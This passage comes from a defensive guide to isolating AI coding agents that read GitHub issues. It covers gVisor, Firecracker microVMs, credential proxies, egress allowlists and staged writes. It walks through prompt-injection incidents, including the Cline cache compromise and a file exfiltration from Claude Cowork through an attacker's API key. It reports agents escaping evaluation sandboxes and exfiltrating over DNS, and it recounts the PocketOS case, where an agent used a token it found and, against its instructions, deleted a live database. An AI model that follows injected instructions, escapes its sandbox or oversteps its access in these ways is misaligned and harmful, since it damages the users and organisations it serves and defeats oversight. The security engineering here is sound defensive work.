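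For everything else, a maintainer has to reproduce the fault by hand or pass the issue to version B. Sending only selected issues reduces how much hostile text the agent reads, but those issues can still contain it, as Guan's attack on Copilot showed.

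## A separate kernel and a fresh machine for each task

Any issue the team passes to version B can end up as commands in a shell. A per-task sandbox limits the damage because the commands run on a kernel that the release job doesn't use, and the operator destroys the whole environment when the task ends.

### One file opened in three arrangements

Suppose the agent is trying to reproduce the export fault, and its test program makes a system call to open a file called "my report.csv". In an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles the entire call.

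gVisor, which Google developed, adds a user-space kernel, a program that runs on the host as an ordinary process and answers the task's system calls itself. When the test program asks for the file, gVisor intercepts the call, looks up the path, checks the permissions and returns the result. It calls the host's kernel only for things it can't provide alone, such as the contents of the disk. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, a paper from Amazon Web Services (AWS), explain that such designs look like a complete operating system to the program but need far less of the host's kernel. To reach the host, an attacker would normally need a flaw in gVisor and then another in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor still calls.

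A microVM is a virtual machine with very few emulated devices, built to start fast and use little memory. AWS wrote Firecracker to run microVMs and released it as open source in 2018. In a microVM, the test program's call goes to the guest's own Linux kernel, which looks for the file on a virtual disk. To read that disk, the guest kernel sends a request to the virtual machine monitor, which runs as a process on the host and fetches the data there. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) describes the monitor as setting up the virtualization, managing memory, and handling input and output. Firecracker's developers chose a virtual disk over a shared folder for security. File system code is large and complex, and using a virtual disk keeps much of the host's file system code out of the guest's reach.

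The agent may well take over the guest's kernel, for instance through a bug like Copy Fail. Firecracker's design allows for that by treating the guest kernel as untrusted. The agent would still have to get through the monitor or KVM to reach the host. A wrapper called the jailer starts the monitor without privileges, in a nearly empty filesystem, and with a filter that permits only 24 system calls and restricts their arguments. An agent that took control of the monitor would therefore need another bug to escape these restrictions. A flaw in KVM could let the agent bypass both the monitor and the jailer, because KVM is part of the host's kernel.

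A full virtual machine handles the file the same way but usually relies on more code. QEMU, a common monitor for KVM, had more than 1.4 million lines when Agache and colleagues examined it, and it could emulate over 40 devices, including sound and video hardware. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines and emulated a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. Line count is only a rough guide to security, but version B doesn't need a sound card, and code that emulates one gives an attacker more to probe.

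Kata Containers packages a virtual machine so that ordinary container tools can start it. The isolation boundary depends on which virtual machine monitor Kata runs on. Agache and colleagues counted Kata among the projects based on QEMU, while Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, lists it as a microVM. An operator should therefore check which monitor an installation uses.

| Arrangement | What answers the system call | What an attacker must defeat to reach the host |
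|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel, through the calls the filter allows |
| gVisor | gVisor's user-space kernel | gVisor, then the host's kernel through the calls gVisor makes |
| Firecracker microVM | The guest's kernel | KVM, or the monitor and its confinement |
| Full virtual machine with QEMU | The guest's kernel | KVM, or a much larger monitor and any confinement the operator adds |

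### Flaws in the stronger boundaries

Januscape, the 2026 escape from KVM on the University of Wisconsin–Madison's list, shows that hypervisors also need urgent patches. Firecracker and QEMU both rely on KVM on Linux, so Firecracker's smaller monitor doesn't remove the risk of a KVM flaw. AWS patches its Firecracker hosts by replacing each one with a machine built from an updated image, because it found that updating software in place left large fleets inconsistent.

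The argument for virtual machines is that they expose fewer bugs to an attacker. Agache and colleagues cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, and in their experience a virtual machine monitor mostly uses that code. A hostile program in a container can also look for bugs in rarely used system calls, unless the filter blocks those calls.

Processors can also leak data between virtual machines. Attacks like Spectre and Meltdown infer secret values from side effects of the processor's work, such as small timing differences. Agache and colleagues say that no single layer can stop all of these attacks on existing processors. They recommend several precautions for hosts that run untrusted code, including turning off the feature that lets two tasks share a processor core and preventing virtual machines from sharing memory pages or files. Some of these precautions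 reduce performance, and they accept that operators in less demanding settings may skip them. In the nightly example, the release job's signing key passes through the memory of the same build server, so moving version B to a different physical machine protects the key in a way that a hypervisor on the build server can't.

Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors in its products have been dependable, and that the component that failed was a proxy it wrote itself. This is one company's experience over about two years. It suggests that a team should first review the code it wrote to connect the sandbox to everything else, but it doesn't show that gVisor has no exploitable bugs. gVisor processes hostile requests and runs on a host kernel that has bugs of its own.

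An agent can also get out through the network, and a separate kernel does not prevent this. Prasakis describes the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The agents found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, got past the controls between the sandbox and outside systems, and reached the internet.

### The life of a per-task sandbox

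For version B, a per-task sandbox could go through these steps:

1. The operator starts a machine from an image or a snapshot, which is a saved copy of a machine after its set-up.
2. A trusted program outside the machine supplies the text of one issue and a copy of the project's code.
3. The agent works under limits on time, memory and disk space. Firecracker can also cap each machine's disk and network traffic, so that one busy task doesn't slow the others.
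4. The outside program collects a draft reply and a log, and treats both as untrusted data.
5. The operator stops the machine and deletes its disk.

The last step removes anything malicious the agent installed and anything private it copied to the disk. Without it, a program planted on Monday could still be running on Tuesday and read Tuesday's issues.

If one machine handles a whole night's issues, a hostile issue could lead the agent to alter the compiler, which would falsify the results for every later issue that night. Starting a new machine for each issue prevents this.

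Some services keep a microVM for longer than one task. AWS Lambda runs customers' short programs in response to events, such as incoming web requests. Each of its Firecracker microVMs belongs to a single customer function but handles many events, one after another, for up to 12 hours. Agache and colleagues illustrate this with a function that adds one to a counter, which keeps rising because each event reuses the same machine and process. This separates customers from each other, but it wouldn't separate one issue from the next if version B ran there.

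Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in microVMs on a developer's computer, also keeps each machine after a task ends. According to Docker's *Architecture*, installed packages, images and the agent's history all persist until the user removes the sandbox. An operator who wants a new machine for every task has to script the removal.

Deleting the machine also deletes the files that would explain a strange reply if a maintainer finds one later. The operator should therefore save the log before deleting the machine, and preferably record the agent's commands from outside it, because an agent with root access can rewrite any log inside.

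### Files that outlast the machine

Deleting the machine doesn't undo changes the agent made outside it. These are most often in a workspace, a folder that the host shares with the sandbox so that the agent can edit a project directly. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), by a member of the company's programme for community experts, warns that such a folder contains files that run automatically during ordinary work. One example is a Git hook, a small program that the version-control software Git runs at certain moments, such as after a commit. An agent could write a hook inside the sandbox, and the developer's next commit would run it on the host with the developer's privileges. Git doesn't list hooks among a project's changes, so a developer reviewing those changes wouldn't see it.

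On the build server, such a folder could undo most of the benefit of a separate kernel. If version B worked in the folder the release job builds from, it could change a build script that the release job would then run beside the signing key. The agent should get a copy of the code instead. Docker made this easier in version 0.42.0 of its sandbox tool, which can create a sandbox without any folder from the host.

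Memory files cause a similar problem without any program running on the host. Many agents keep notes between runs, or load a standing file of instructions when they start. Anthropic warns that an injection in one of these files, or in the stored state of a scheduled agent, comes back every time the agent starts. Suppose version B keeps a list of faults it has seen before. A hostile issue on Monday could lead the agent to add a sentence to that list, and every new machine from Tuesday on would load it. The team can let the agent propose notes and have a maintainer add them to the file.

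In Docker Sandboxes, supported agents in different sandboxes share a store of skills on the host, and by default they can write to it. A compromised agent might therefore change instructions that an agent in another sandbox reads later.

Snapshots can also preserve an attacker's changes. SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, has a command that saves installed packages and settings for later machines. Prasakis added the command because users disliked repeating the setup. For an unattended job, the operator should make the snapshot from a clean machine before any agent has read an issue, and not let the agent save a new one.

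### The Cline package compromise

A shared build cache exposed the software company Cline in a case that closely resembles version B. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's own account. On 21 December 2025 Cline added a workflow in which Claude analysed incoming issues and could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. The job ran on a disposable machine with a token that could read the code and write to issues but couldn't change the code. Willison (2026) adds that the job had no access to the secrets for publishing releases.

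Cline's nightly release job did have those secrets. Both jobs used the same cache, where GitHub keeps files such as downloaded packages between runs to save time. A hostile issue title could lead Claude to run an attacker's code in the triage job. That code could replace files in the cache, and the release job would load them the next time it ran.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act on the report until he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials, but staff deleted the wrong token for the npm package registry. The exposed token stayed active, and the management page they used to check their work didn't show it.

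On 17 February somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline compared the package with the previous release and found only one change, an added instruction that installed a second agent called OpenClaw. The altered package was available for about eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Rizwan describes OpenClaw as a legitimate project that poses no security risk, but users had not agreed to install an agent with full access to their computers.

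Cline confirms the vulnerable workflow, the shared cache and the unauthorized release, but the link between them is less certain. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker obtained the token. Rizwan credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly workflows. Those signs fit the theory that the attacker went through the cache but don't prove it.

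A stronger sandbox around the triage job would not have blocked this route, because the cache was outside the machine and the job could write to it. Cline has removed its AI triage workflows, stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials, and stopped keeping a long-lived npm token. In June 2026, GitHub restricted what less trusted workflows can write to the cache, which addresses the same weakness.

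The team with the nightly job could give version B a cache that only trusted jobs can write to. The agent could then read packages from the cache but could not change what the release job loads.

### Startup time

Agache and colleagues report that Firecracker starts a microVM with a minimal guest kernel and reaches the application's code in less than 125 milliseconds. One host can create up to 150 microVMs per second. Typical virtual machines took seconds to start at the time. These are AWS's 2020 figures for its own software, and they don't carry over to other products. Docker warns that its sandboxes use a different virtual machine monitor and shouldn't be judged by Firecracker's numbers.

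How much 125 milliseconds matters depends on the length of the task:

- For an agent that works for three minutes, it adds 0.125 ÷ 180, or about 0.07%.
- For a script that finishes in 0.2 seconds, it adds 0.125 ÷ 0.2, or 62.5%.

Version A may well be closer to the second case, but it runs once a night and nobody is waiting for it. The delay matters for a service like Lambda, which starts many short tasks while users wait. AWS found even 125 milliseconds too slow, so each Lambda host keeps a few microVMs running in reserve. The average number a host needs is the task arrival rate multiplied by the time a machine takes to start. At eight tasks a second, that is 8 × 0.125, or one machine. If each machine took two seconds to start, the host would need 16.

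Boot time leaves out most of the preparation. A host that doesn't already have the image must download it first. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, 2026) used a general-purpose image of about 1.1 gigabytes for their agents. At 100 megabits per second, that download takes about 88 seconds, roughly 700 times as long as the boot.

The agent may then need software that the image lacks. In one of Cheng and colleagues' chemistry tasks, a model installed a package that didn't work, then a Java runtime, then another library, and didn't run the tool it needed until its 18th turn. On a new machine, the next agent with a similar task would have to repeat this. If version B handles 40 issues a night on separate machines and needs two minutes on each to install the project's dependencies, then in total installation takes 80 minutes and booting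 takes five seconds. A snapshot with the dependencies installed would save nearly all of the 80 minutes, provided the operator rebuilds it when the dependencies change.

### Speed and memory during the run

A sandbox can also slow the task itself. Cheng and colleagues ran agents in ordinary Docker containers with four different models and found that executing commands took 1.9% to 3.5% of the total time. The models spent most of the rest generating text. If a stronger sandbox made commands take twice as long, these tasks would take at most 3.5% longer.

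Their tasks were mostly questions about mathematics, science and long documents. Version B compiles a project and runs its tests, so it probably spends a larger share of its time on commands. If that share were 40%, the same doubling would make the whole run 40% longer.

gVisor's effect on speed depends on how often a program makes system calls. A long calculation makes few of them and should run at nearly its normal speed. Installing a package can involve opening and writing thousands of small files, and gVisor has to handle each of those calls in its own code before some of them go on to the host. A virtual machine has the opposite profile in part, because the guest's kernel answers most calls directly and the extra work comes when the task uses the disk or the network. An operator who is choosing between them can time the project's own build and tests in both.

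In a test described in a Docker article, building the same website on an Apple computer took 104.62 seconds outside the sandbox and 88.58 seconds inside it. The article attributes the difference to normal variation between runs and concludes that the sandbox adds essentially no overhead. A single pair of runs is too little evidence for that conclusion. Docker's containers on a Mac also normally run inside a Linux virtual machine, as Prasakis notes of several container-based sandboxes, so the test probably compared two virtual machines. It doesn't show how much speed version B would lose by moving from a container on a Linux server to a microVM.

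The same test uncovered a compatibility problem. One of the website's dependencies assumed 4-kilobyte memory pages, but the sandbox used 16-kilobyte pages. The build finished correctly but reported a failure, and the author took half an hour to find the cause. An unattended job would have marked the run as failed.

Memory is seldom the limit for a job like version B. Cheng and colleagues measured about 50 megabytes for an idle container and 200 at its peak, so 512 of them took up 5% of a server with two terabytes of memory. Firecracker's monitor adds less than 5 megabytes per machine, or less than 2.6 gigabytes for 512 machines. The guest, including its kernel, uses additional memory. Docker Sandboxes takes more disk space than ordinary containers because each sandbox stores its own copy of every image it downloads.

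### Set-up work

Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) currently ran them in an isolated environment and 35 had never done so. Among the 33 current and former users of isolated environments, eight complained about setting everything up from scratch, eight complained about networking, and only four said the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine.

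The respondents came mainly from Prasakis's professional network and university courses, and a third worked in security, so Prasakis expects the real share of sandbox users to be considerably lower. The survey also covered people who work with an agent interactively. The operator of a nightly job, by contrast, sets up the environment once and doesn't need to paste pictures into it, but still has to configure the system image, the network and file transfer correctly. For a small team, that work may cost more than the computing time.

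### How companies isolate their agents

Anthropic isolates its products in different ways. On claude.ai, Claude runs users' code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a filesystem that lasts for one session. The user's computer isn't involved, and Anthropic's main concern is to protect its own systems and keep customers isolated from each other.

Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, runs in a full virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic chose this because it can't expect office workers to judge whether a shell command is safe. The virtual machine can reach only Claude's settings folder and the folders the user selects. Users can make a folder read-only, or allow changes but forbid deletion. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work if Claude gained root access inside the machine.

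At first, the whole agent, including the agent loop, ran inside Cowork's virtual machine, so Cowork stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the loop outside and left only code execution inside. Claude can now respond when the machine crashes and help the user find the cause. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the code can reach.

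The original design had the advantage of keeping everything inside the machine, so no outside component could exempt a command from the isolation. In the newer arrangement, the loop runs on the host, and a programming mistake could let it run a command there. If version B uses this arrangement, its harness should stop the job when the sandbox is unavailable and never fall back to running commands on the build server.

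Anthropic also moved some of the connectors that link Claude to other programs out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there and tended to break when the machine updated, and some needed access to programs on the host. The virtual machine doesn't restrict connectors that run on the host, so administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

Companies that evaluated Cowork found that their security software couldn't inspect it. Many firms install endpoint detection tools, which monitor the processes on each employee's computer for signs of an attack. These tools normally rely on the host's kernel to track what programs do. Cowork's programs run on the guest's kernel, so the tools detect only a single hypervisor process, not the programs inside it. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring. A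 team that puts version B in a microVM will have the same gap unless it installs monitoring in the guest or records commands in the harness.

Docker's *Why MicroVMs* describes giving each agent session its own microVM with a private Docker service. An agent can have root access inside the microVM and build images without the host's control socket or privileged mode, because its commands go to the private service instead of the host's.

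Several companies sell similar isolation as a cloud service. Prasakis names E2B and Vercel Sandbox as major commercial platforms that run agents in microVMs, and Docker lists Modal as a service that uses gVisor. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) says the web version of Claude Code runs each session in its own isolated sandbox in the cloud, but it doesn't specify the type of boundary. With such a service, the team no longer has to patch the hypervisor, and the agent runs on infrastructure separate from the build server. The team still has to find out whether each task gets a new machine and what the service keeps between sessions.

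### Claude Code's operating-system sandbox

Claude Code on a developer's computer can use a much lighter sandbox. It relies on Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, or on bubblewrap, a Linux program that creates namespaces without root. Neither starts a new kernel or a container. In Anthropic's internal use, this sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because Claude could run most commands within set limits without asking.

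By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the current project folder, and it can reach the network only through a proxy that asks the user about each new address. The limits also apply to every program the command starts. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* states that the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary", and several of its defaults suit a developer at the keyboard better than a job that runs at night:

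- If the sandbox can't start because a required program is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it.
- A command that fails because of the sandbox can run again outside it, subject to the usual permission rules.
- Commands can read most of the disk, including files that hold cloud credentials and login keys.
- Commands inherit the environment variables of the process that started them, along with any secrets in those variables.

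An operator can change all four. One setting stops Claude Code from starting without the sandbox, and another disables the second attempt. The operator can also block credential folders and remove Anthropic's and cloud providers' credentials from the environment. Even then, the sandbox covers only shell commands, while Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files use a separate permission system. Docker commands don't work inside the sandbox, so an agent that builds images needs an exception to run them outside it.

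The host's kernel still handles every system call, so a bug like Copy Fail could threaten the host, as it does with an ordinary container. Running bubblewrap inside an unprivileged container can also require a mode that Anthropic says considerably weakens security and should be used only if something else provides the isolation. Prasakis leaves open how Seatbelt compares with a microVM, because that depends on which attacks the operator expects.

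Version B reads text from strangers on a machine that also handles a signing key, so this sandbox is too weak to be its only boundary. The sandbox can still help inside a microVM by keeping the agent's commands from altering the project's tools or reading files they don't need.

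## Credentials and outgoing traffic

If version B of the nightly job has a token that can delete the project's releases, the token works as well inside a flawless virtual machine as on the build server. The safety of outside accounts therefore depends on which credentials the agent can use and which addresses it can reach.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and hosts it with the cloud provider Railway. In late April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. PC Gamer quotes the founder, Jer Crane, who says the agent "was working on a routine task in our staging environment", a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an unrelated token it had found. The volume held the live database and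 its backups, and a single request deleted it in nine seconds.

No attacker was involved in the database deletion. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full.

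Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side. The agent found the token in a file on the developer's machine, and Railway's API accepted the request as it would have accepted one from a CI job. A virtual machine without the developer's files would have kept the agent from finding the token, but it would not have helped if the operator had given the agent the same token for its work.

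Railway issues tokens with different levels of access. An account token gives access to every workspace the user belongs to, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to one project, which the user can narrow to a single environment, such as staging. The agent had found an account token. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's screens didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. With a token for the staging environment only, the agent could have made the same bad decision, but it couldn't have touched the production volume.

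Railway also added a delay to volume deletions made through its API. The API used to remove volumes immediately, while the dashboard kept them for 48 hours. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, extends the 48-hour delay to the API. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If a job deletes a volume at 2 a.m. on Saturday, the delay ends at 2 a.m. on Monday, before most teams are back at work. The delay also doesn't help with records that an agent overwrites in an existing database.

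### Secrets that only the setup script can read

Some credentials, such as a key for a private package registry, are needed only while a task prepares its environment. To handle these, OpenAI's coding agent Codex divides each cloud task into two phases, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*. Codex first creates a container, downloads the project's code and runs a setup script, which has internet access and can read the secrets. It then removes the secrets and starts the agent. The agent phase is offline by default, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* confirms, though the user can allow limited or unrestricted internet access.

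An agent can't leak a key that is removed before it starts, but an operator can undo this protection. Codex keeps ordinary environment variables for the whole task, so a key stored as a variable instead of a secret stays readable. The setup script might also copy the key into a configuration file, because many package managers read keys from one. That copy remains after the original is removed, and it could be present in later tasks because Codex can reuse a saved container for up to 12 hours.

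Code that runs during setup can also read the secrets, so a malicious package installed by the setup script would have the same access to them as the malicious action had in the tj-actions attack. The team with the nightly job should therefore let the setup script install only reviewed dependencies, and leave anything an issue asks for to the agent phase.

This method doesn't work for a credential that the agent needs during the task. Version B has to call the model service for as long as it runs and post a reply at the end.

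### Credential proxies and placeholders

For those requests, the operator can use a credential proxy, a trusted process outside the sandbox that adds the credential to approved requests. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes the proxy in Docker Sandboxes. For a reply from version B, it would work as follows:

1. The agent's program sends its request with a placeholder where the token belongs.
2. The proxy, which runs on the host, intercepts the request and checks whether it matches a service for which the operator has stored a credential.
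3. The proxy looks up the real token and overwrites the authentication header, the part of the request that identifies the sender.
4. The proxy forwards the request to GitHub.

The agent never holds the token, so it can't print the token in a public comment, as the agents in the Comment and Control attack did. Anthropic recommends this arrangement for high-security deployments of Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends it for credentials that belong to outside services. *Sandbox security* also warns against the common practice of keeping a key in a secrets manager but then copying it into the sandbox's environment, where code that the agent writes can still read it.

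*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) presents a stricter version, part of an open-source system that runs each task in a Firecracker microVM. The operator ties each secret to one header and to exact host names. Inside the microVM, the agent sees only a placeholder that ends in 32 random-looking characters. When the placeholder arrives in the right header on its way to the right host, the proxy replaces it with the real value. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request and records the attempt. The proxy also removes the real value from responses, in case the service repeats it.

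Exact host names matter because a broader rule could let the secret reach a server that somebody else controls. Docker likewise requires exact names for custom secrets and rejects wildcards and IP addresses.

Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a proxy has to decrypt a request before it can change a header. For each microVM, Tracekit Box creates a certificate authority that the programs inside trust, and restricts it to the hosts that have secrets, so the proxy can read traffic to those hosts. For other encrypted connections, the proxy can read only the host, the port and the server's name, unless the operator turns on inspection for every permitted host. Inspecting every permitted host stops some programs from working, because they accept only preset certificates.

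All 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks passed. In one, a test server received the real secret while the microVM held only the placeholder. In another, the proxy blocked the same placeholder in a different header. But the checks were scripted attacks on known weak points, and Ghosh acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the system with a capable agent trying to escape. The first version also runs Firecracker without the jailer, one of the layers that protect the host.

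The project's own fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of malformed inputs, found nine flaws. Ghosh reports that all nine are now fixed. In the most serious flaw, an oddly formed request could make the proxy attach the real secret to a request that named another host, while the log showed only the permitted one. A proxy like this holds every secret and reads whatever the agent sends it, so a team that writes its own should test it at least as thoroughly.

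### Requests that the proxy approves

A credential proxy stops an agent from copying a token but not from using it. Docker's proxy can take its GitHub token from the developer's own command-line login. According to Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools*, the agent can then open issues and pull requests and post comments just as it could from the host. A prompt injection can make the agent do any of these things, and GitHub would record them as the developer's actions.

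If the PocketOS agent had worked through a proxy that added the same account token to every request for Railway, the deletion would still have succeeded. Railway's API receives different operations at one address, and the request body determines whether a request reads a setting or deletes a volume, so the proxy might not have been able to identify the deletion by its address. A proxy could read the body and block deletions, but the operator would have to update its rules as the API changed. A token that can't delete production volumes is simpler and doesn't depend on the proxy.

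Any program in the sandbox may be able to use the proxy, including programs the agent didn't write. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns operators not to rely on its model proxy to distinguish between callers inside the agent's container. A malicious package that version B installs could therefore run up the operator's bill with the model service without access to the key.

Tokens can also be short-lived. Claude Cowork gives its virtual machine a token with reduced permissions that lasts for one session, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own login. A short lifetime limits what a thief can later do with a stolen copy, but it wouldn't have saved the PocketOS database, because the agent needed only nine seconds. Narrow permissions help far more than early expiry when an agent misuses its own access.

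When a credential has to be inside the sandbox, narrow permissions are the main protection left. OpenAI's hosted agents need a key in the environment to connect it to OpenAI's service, and code the agent writes can read that key. OpenAI limits the damage by allowing the key only to connect environments, and tells developers to keep the application's main key outside the sandbox.

### How files left Claude Cowork

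An agent can also leak data without any of the operator's credentials if it can reach somewhere to send it. Operators try to prevent this with an egress allowlist, a list of the network destinations a task may contact. A proxy or firewall outside the agent's control usually enforces the list. For version B, the list would include GitHub, the model service and the package registries the project uses.

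Claude Cowork had a list of addresses it could send traffic to. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the list was there to protect users from prompt injections that steal data. The list included Anthropic's own address because Cowork can't work without it.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could use that address. PromptArmor, which sells security monitoring for AI products, published the attack in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and a file found online that contained hidden instructions and a key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload a loan document to the attacker's account in Anthropic's file storage. The document included financial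 figures and parts of social security numbers. Cowork never asked the user for approval.

The virtual machine worked as designed, and the network proxy correctly recognized an approved destination. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this demonstration, but it also got Claude Opus 4.5 to upload customer records in a different scenario. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Anthropic's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it.

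Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it permits every function the agent can reach at that address. Anthropic had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations, and when it allowed its own API, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

The fix is a proxy in Cowork's virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests with the session token that the machine itself received. It therefore rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. However, if code in the machine gained root access, it might be able to interfere with the proxy, since both run on the same kernel.

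Some credential proxies would have stopped this leak as a side effect. Docker's proxy overwrites the authentication header, so it would have replaced the attacker's key with the user's, and the file would have gone to the user's own account. This works only if the service doesn't accept a key anywhere else in the request. Tracekit Box replaces its own placeholder and blocks stray copies of the real secret, but an attacker's key is neither. Ghosh states that the system controls which hosts an agent can reach and doesn't evaluate what the agent sends them, so the leak would probably succeed there.

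Version B has the same problem with GitHub. The agent needs GitHub to do its job, and anyone can open an account there. An attacker could put a token for their own account in an issue and trick the agent into using it to upload any private files it can find. The team should therefore ensure that requests to GitHub can carry only the job's own credential and that the sandbox contains nothing worth stealing.

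### Routes that an allowlist can miss

A permitted host can forward data to a host that isn't on the list. Ghosh's example is the public proxy for packages in the Go programming language, which fetches a package from the host specified in the package's name. An agent that is allowed to contact the proxy can use it to send data to a domain of its choice. The only remedy Ghosh sees is a shorter list. For version B, that could mean installing packages from a copy the team maintains.

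Data can also leave through the Domain Name System (DNS), which a program normally queries for a website's numerical address before contacting the site. An agent can put data into the names it looks up, and the data leaves with the query even if the firewall blocks the connection that would follow. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through DNS because the network filter didn't cover it.

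Tracekit Box closes this route by giving the microVM no network card. The agent has to request each connection from the host, which looks up the name, but only after approval if the name isn't on the allowlist. The host refuses private addresses whatever is on the allowlist, including the address where many cloud machines can get their own credentials. It then connects to the exact address it checked, so changing the name's address after the check can't redirect the connection to a private one.

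By default, Tracekit Box holds a request for an unlisted host for up to two minutes while it waits for somebody to approve it. Nobody is there to approve it during a nightly job, so the request fails. This is safe, but the agent may then waste time trying other ways to get the same file. The operator should review the refused connections after the first few runs and add the hosts the job needs to the list.

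A network access list restricts only the traffic that is checked against it, so the operator has to confirm that no outgoing traffic can bypass it. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that misconfigured network access during security evaluations had let its agents break into three real organizations.

### The parts of GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub combines most of these measures in GitHub Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents as jobs on its automation service. The steps in a job normally share one trust domain, which is suitable when the steps have been reviewed. An agent in that domain could read the job's tokens, interfere with the programs that supply its tools, and contact any address. GitHub therefore assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

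The agent runs in a container on a virtual machine that GitHub provides for the job. Other containers on the same machine control what the agent can reach. One of them, the tool gateway, uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools.

| Part | What it holds | What the agent can do through it |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | The list of permitted domains | Contact those domains |
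| Model proxy | The key for the model service | Send requests to the model |
| Tool gateway | The credentials for outside tools | Use the permitted tools, which can read from GitHub but not write to it |
| Staging server | No access to GitHub's API | Propose changes |
| Write jobs | Tokens for the permitted kinds of change | Nothing directly, because they start after the agent has finished |

Keeping every secret out of the container made it harder to give the agent the tools it needs. Coding agents rely on compilers, interpreters and other programs that earlier steps have installed on the machine. Reinstalling them inside the container would take extra work and require a longer allowlist. GitHub instead gives the agent read-only access to the machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. Its documentation describes a mode in which the agent can also write to the machine's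 home and temporary folders. On a fresh hosted machine these may hold nothing sensitive, but a team that uses its own server should first check what earlier jobs have left there.

GitHub also cleans the text of an issue before the agent reads it. It removes links to domains that aren't on the trusted list, disables tags that would notify other users, strips hidden control characters, and cuts off text beyond half a megabyte or 65,000 lines. These changes block some attacks, but not an instruction written in ordinary English.

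Before the workflow runs, a compiler turns the author's description of it into an ordinary GitHub job. In strict mode, the compiler rejects a workflow that gives the agent write permission or uses wildcards in the list of domains. It also pins outside actions to commit hashes, because tags can be moved.

### Staged writes

A staged write is a change that the agent only proposes, and that a separate trusted step checks and applies. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, sets out how this works. When the agent wants to post a comment, it sends the text to the staging server, which adds the proposal to a file. After the agent has finished, a separate job with permission to write receives the file and performs these steps for each kind of change:

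1. It checks that the proposal has the required form.
2. It compares the number of proposals with the limit the author has set, and rejects the whole batch if there are too many.
3. It cleans the text.
4. It removes links to domains that the author hasn't allowed, if there is a list.
5. It checks that the change applies to a permitted repository, which by default means only the workflow's own.
6. It resolves references to other items, such as an issue that the agent proposed in the same run.
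7. It makes the change on GitHub.

For version B, if the project is written in Python, the main settings might look like this:

```yaml
network:
  allowed:
    - defaults
    - python
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
    max: 1
```

The agent can reach basic services and Python's package registries, and it can propose one comment. Unless the author changes the setting, the comment goes to the issue that started the run, and the agent can't choose another. An injection that once led version B to insult every user with an open issue could now produce at most one insulting comment, under the attacker's own issue. To get this protection, the team has to start a separate run for each issue. A single nightly run isn't started by an issue, so the author would have to let the agent choose where to comment.

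The limit applies to each run, so an attacker who opens 200 issues can start 200 runs and get 200 comments. Because the rule rejects a whole batch, an attacker could also suppress a useful comment with an injection that makes the agent propose a second one, though losing a reply does much less harm than posting something the team never approved.

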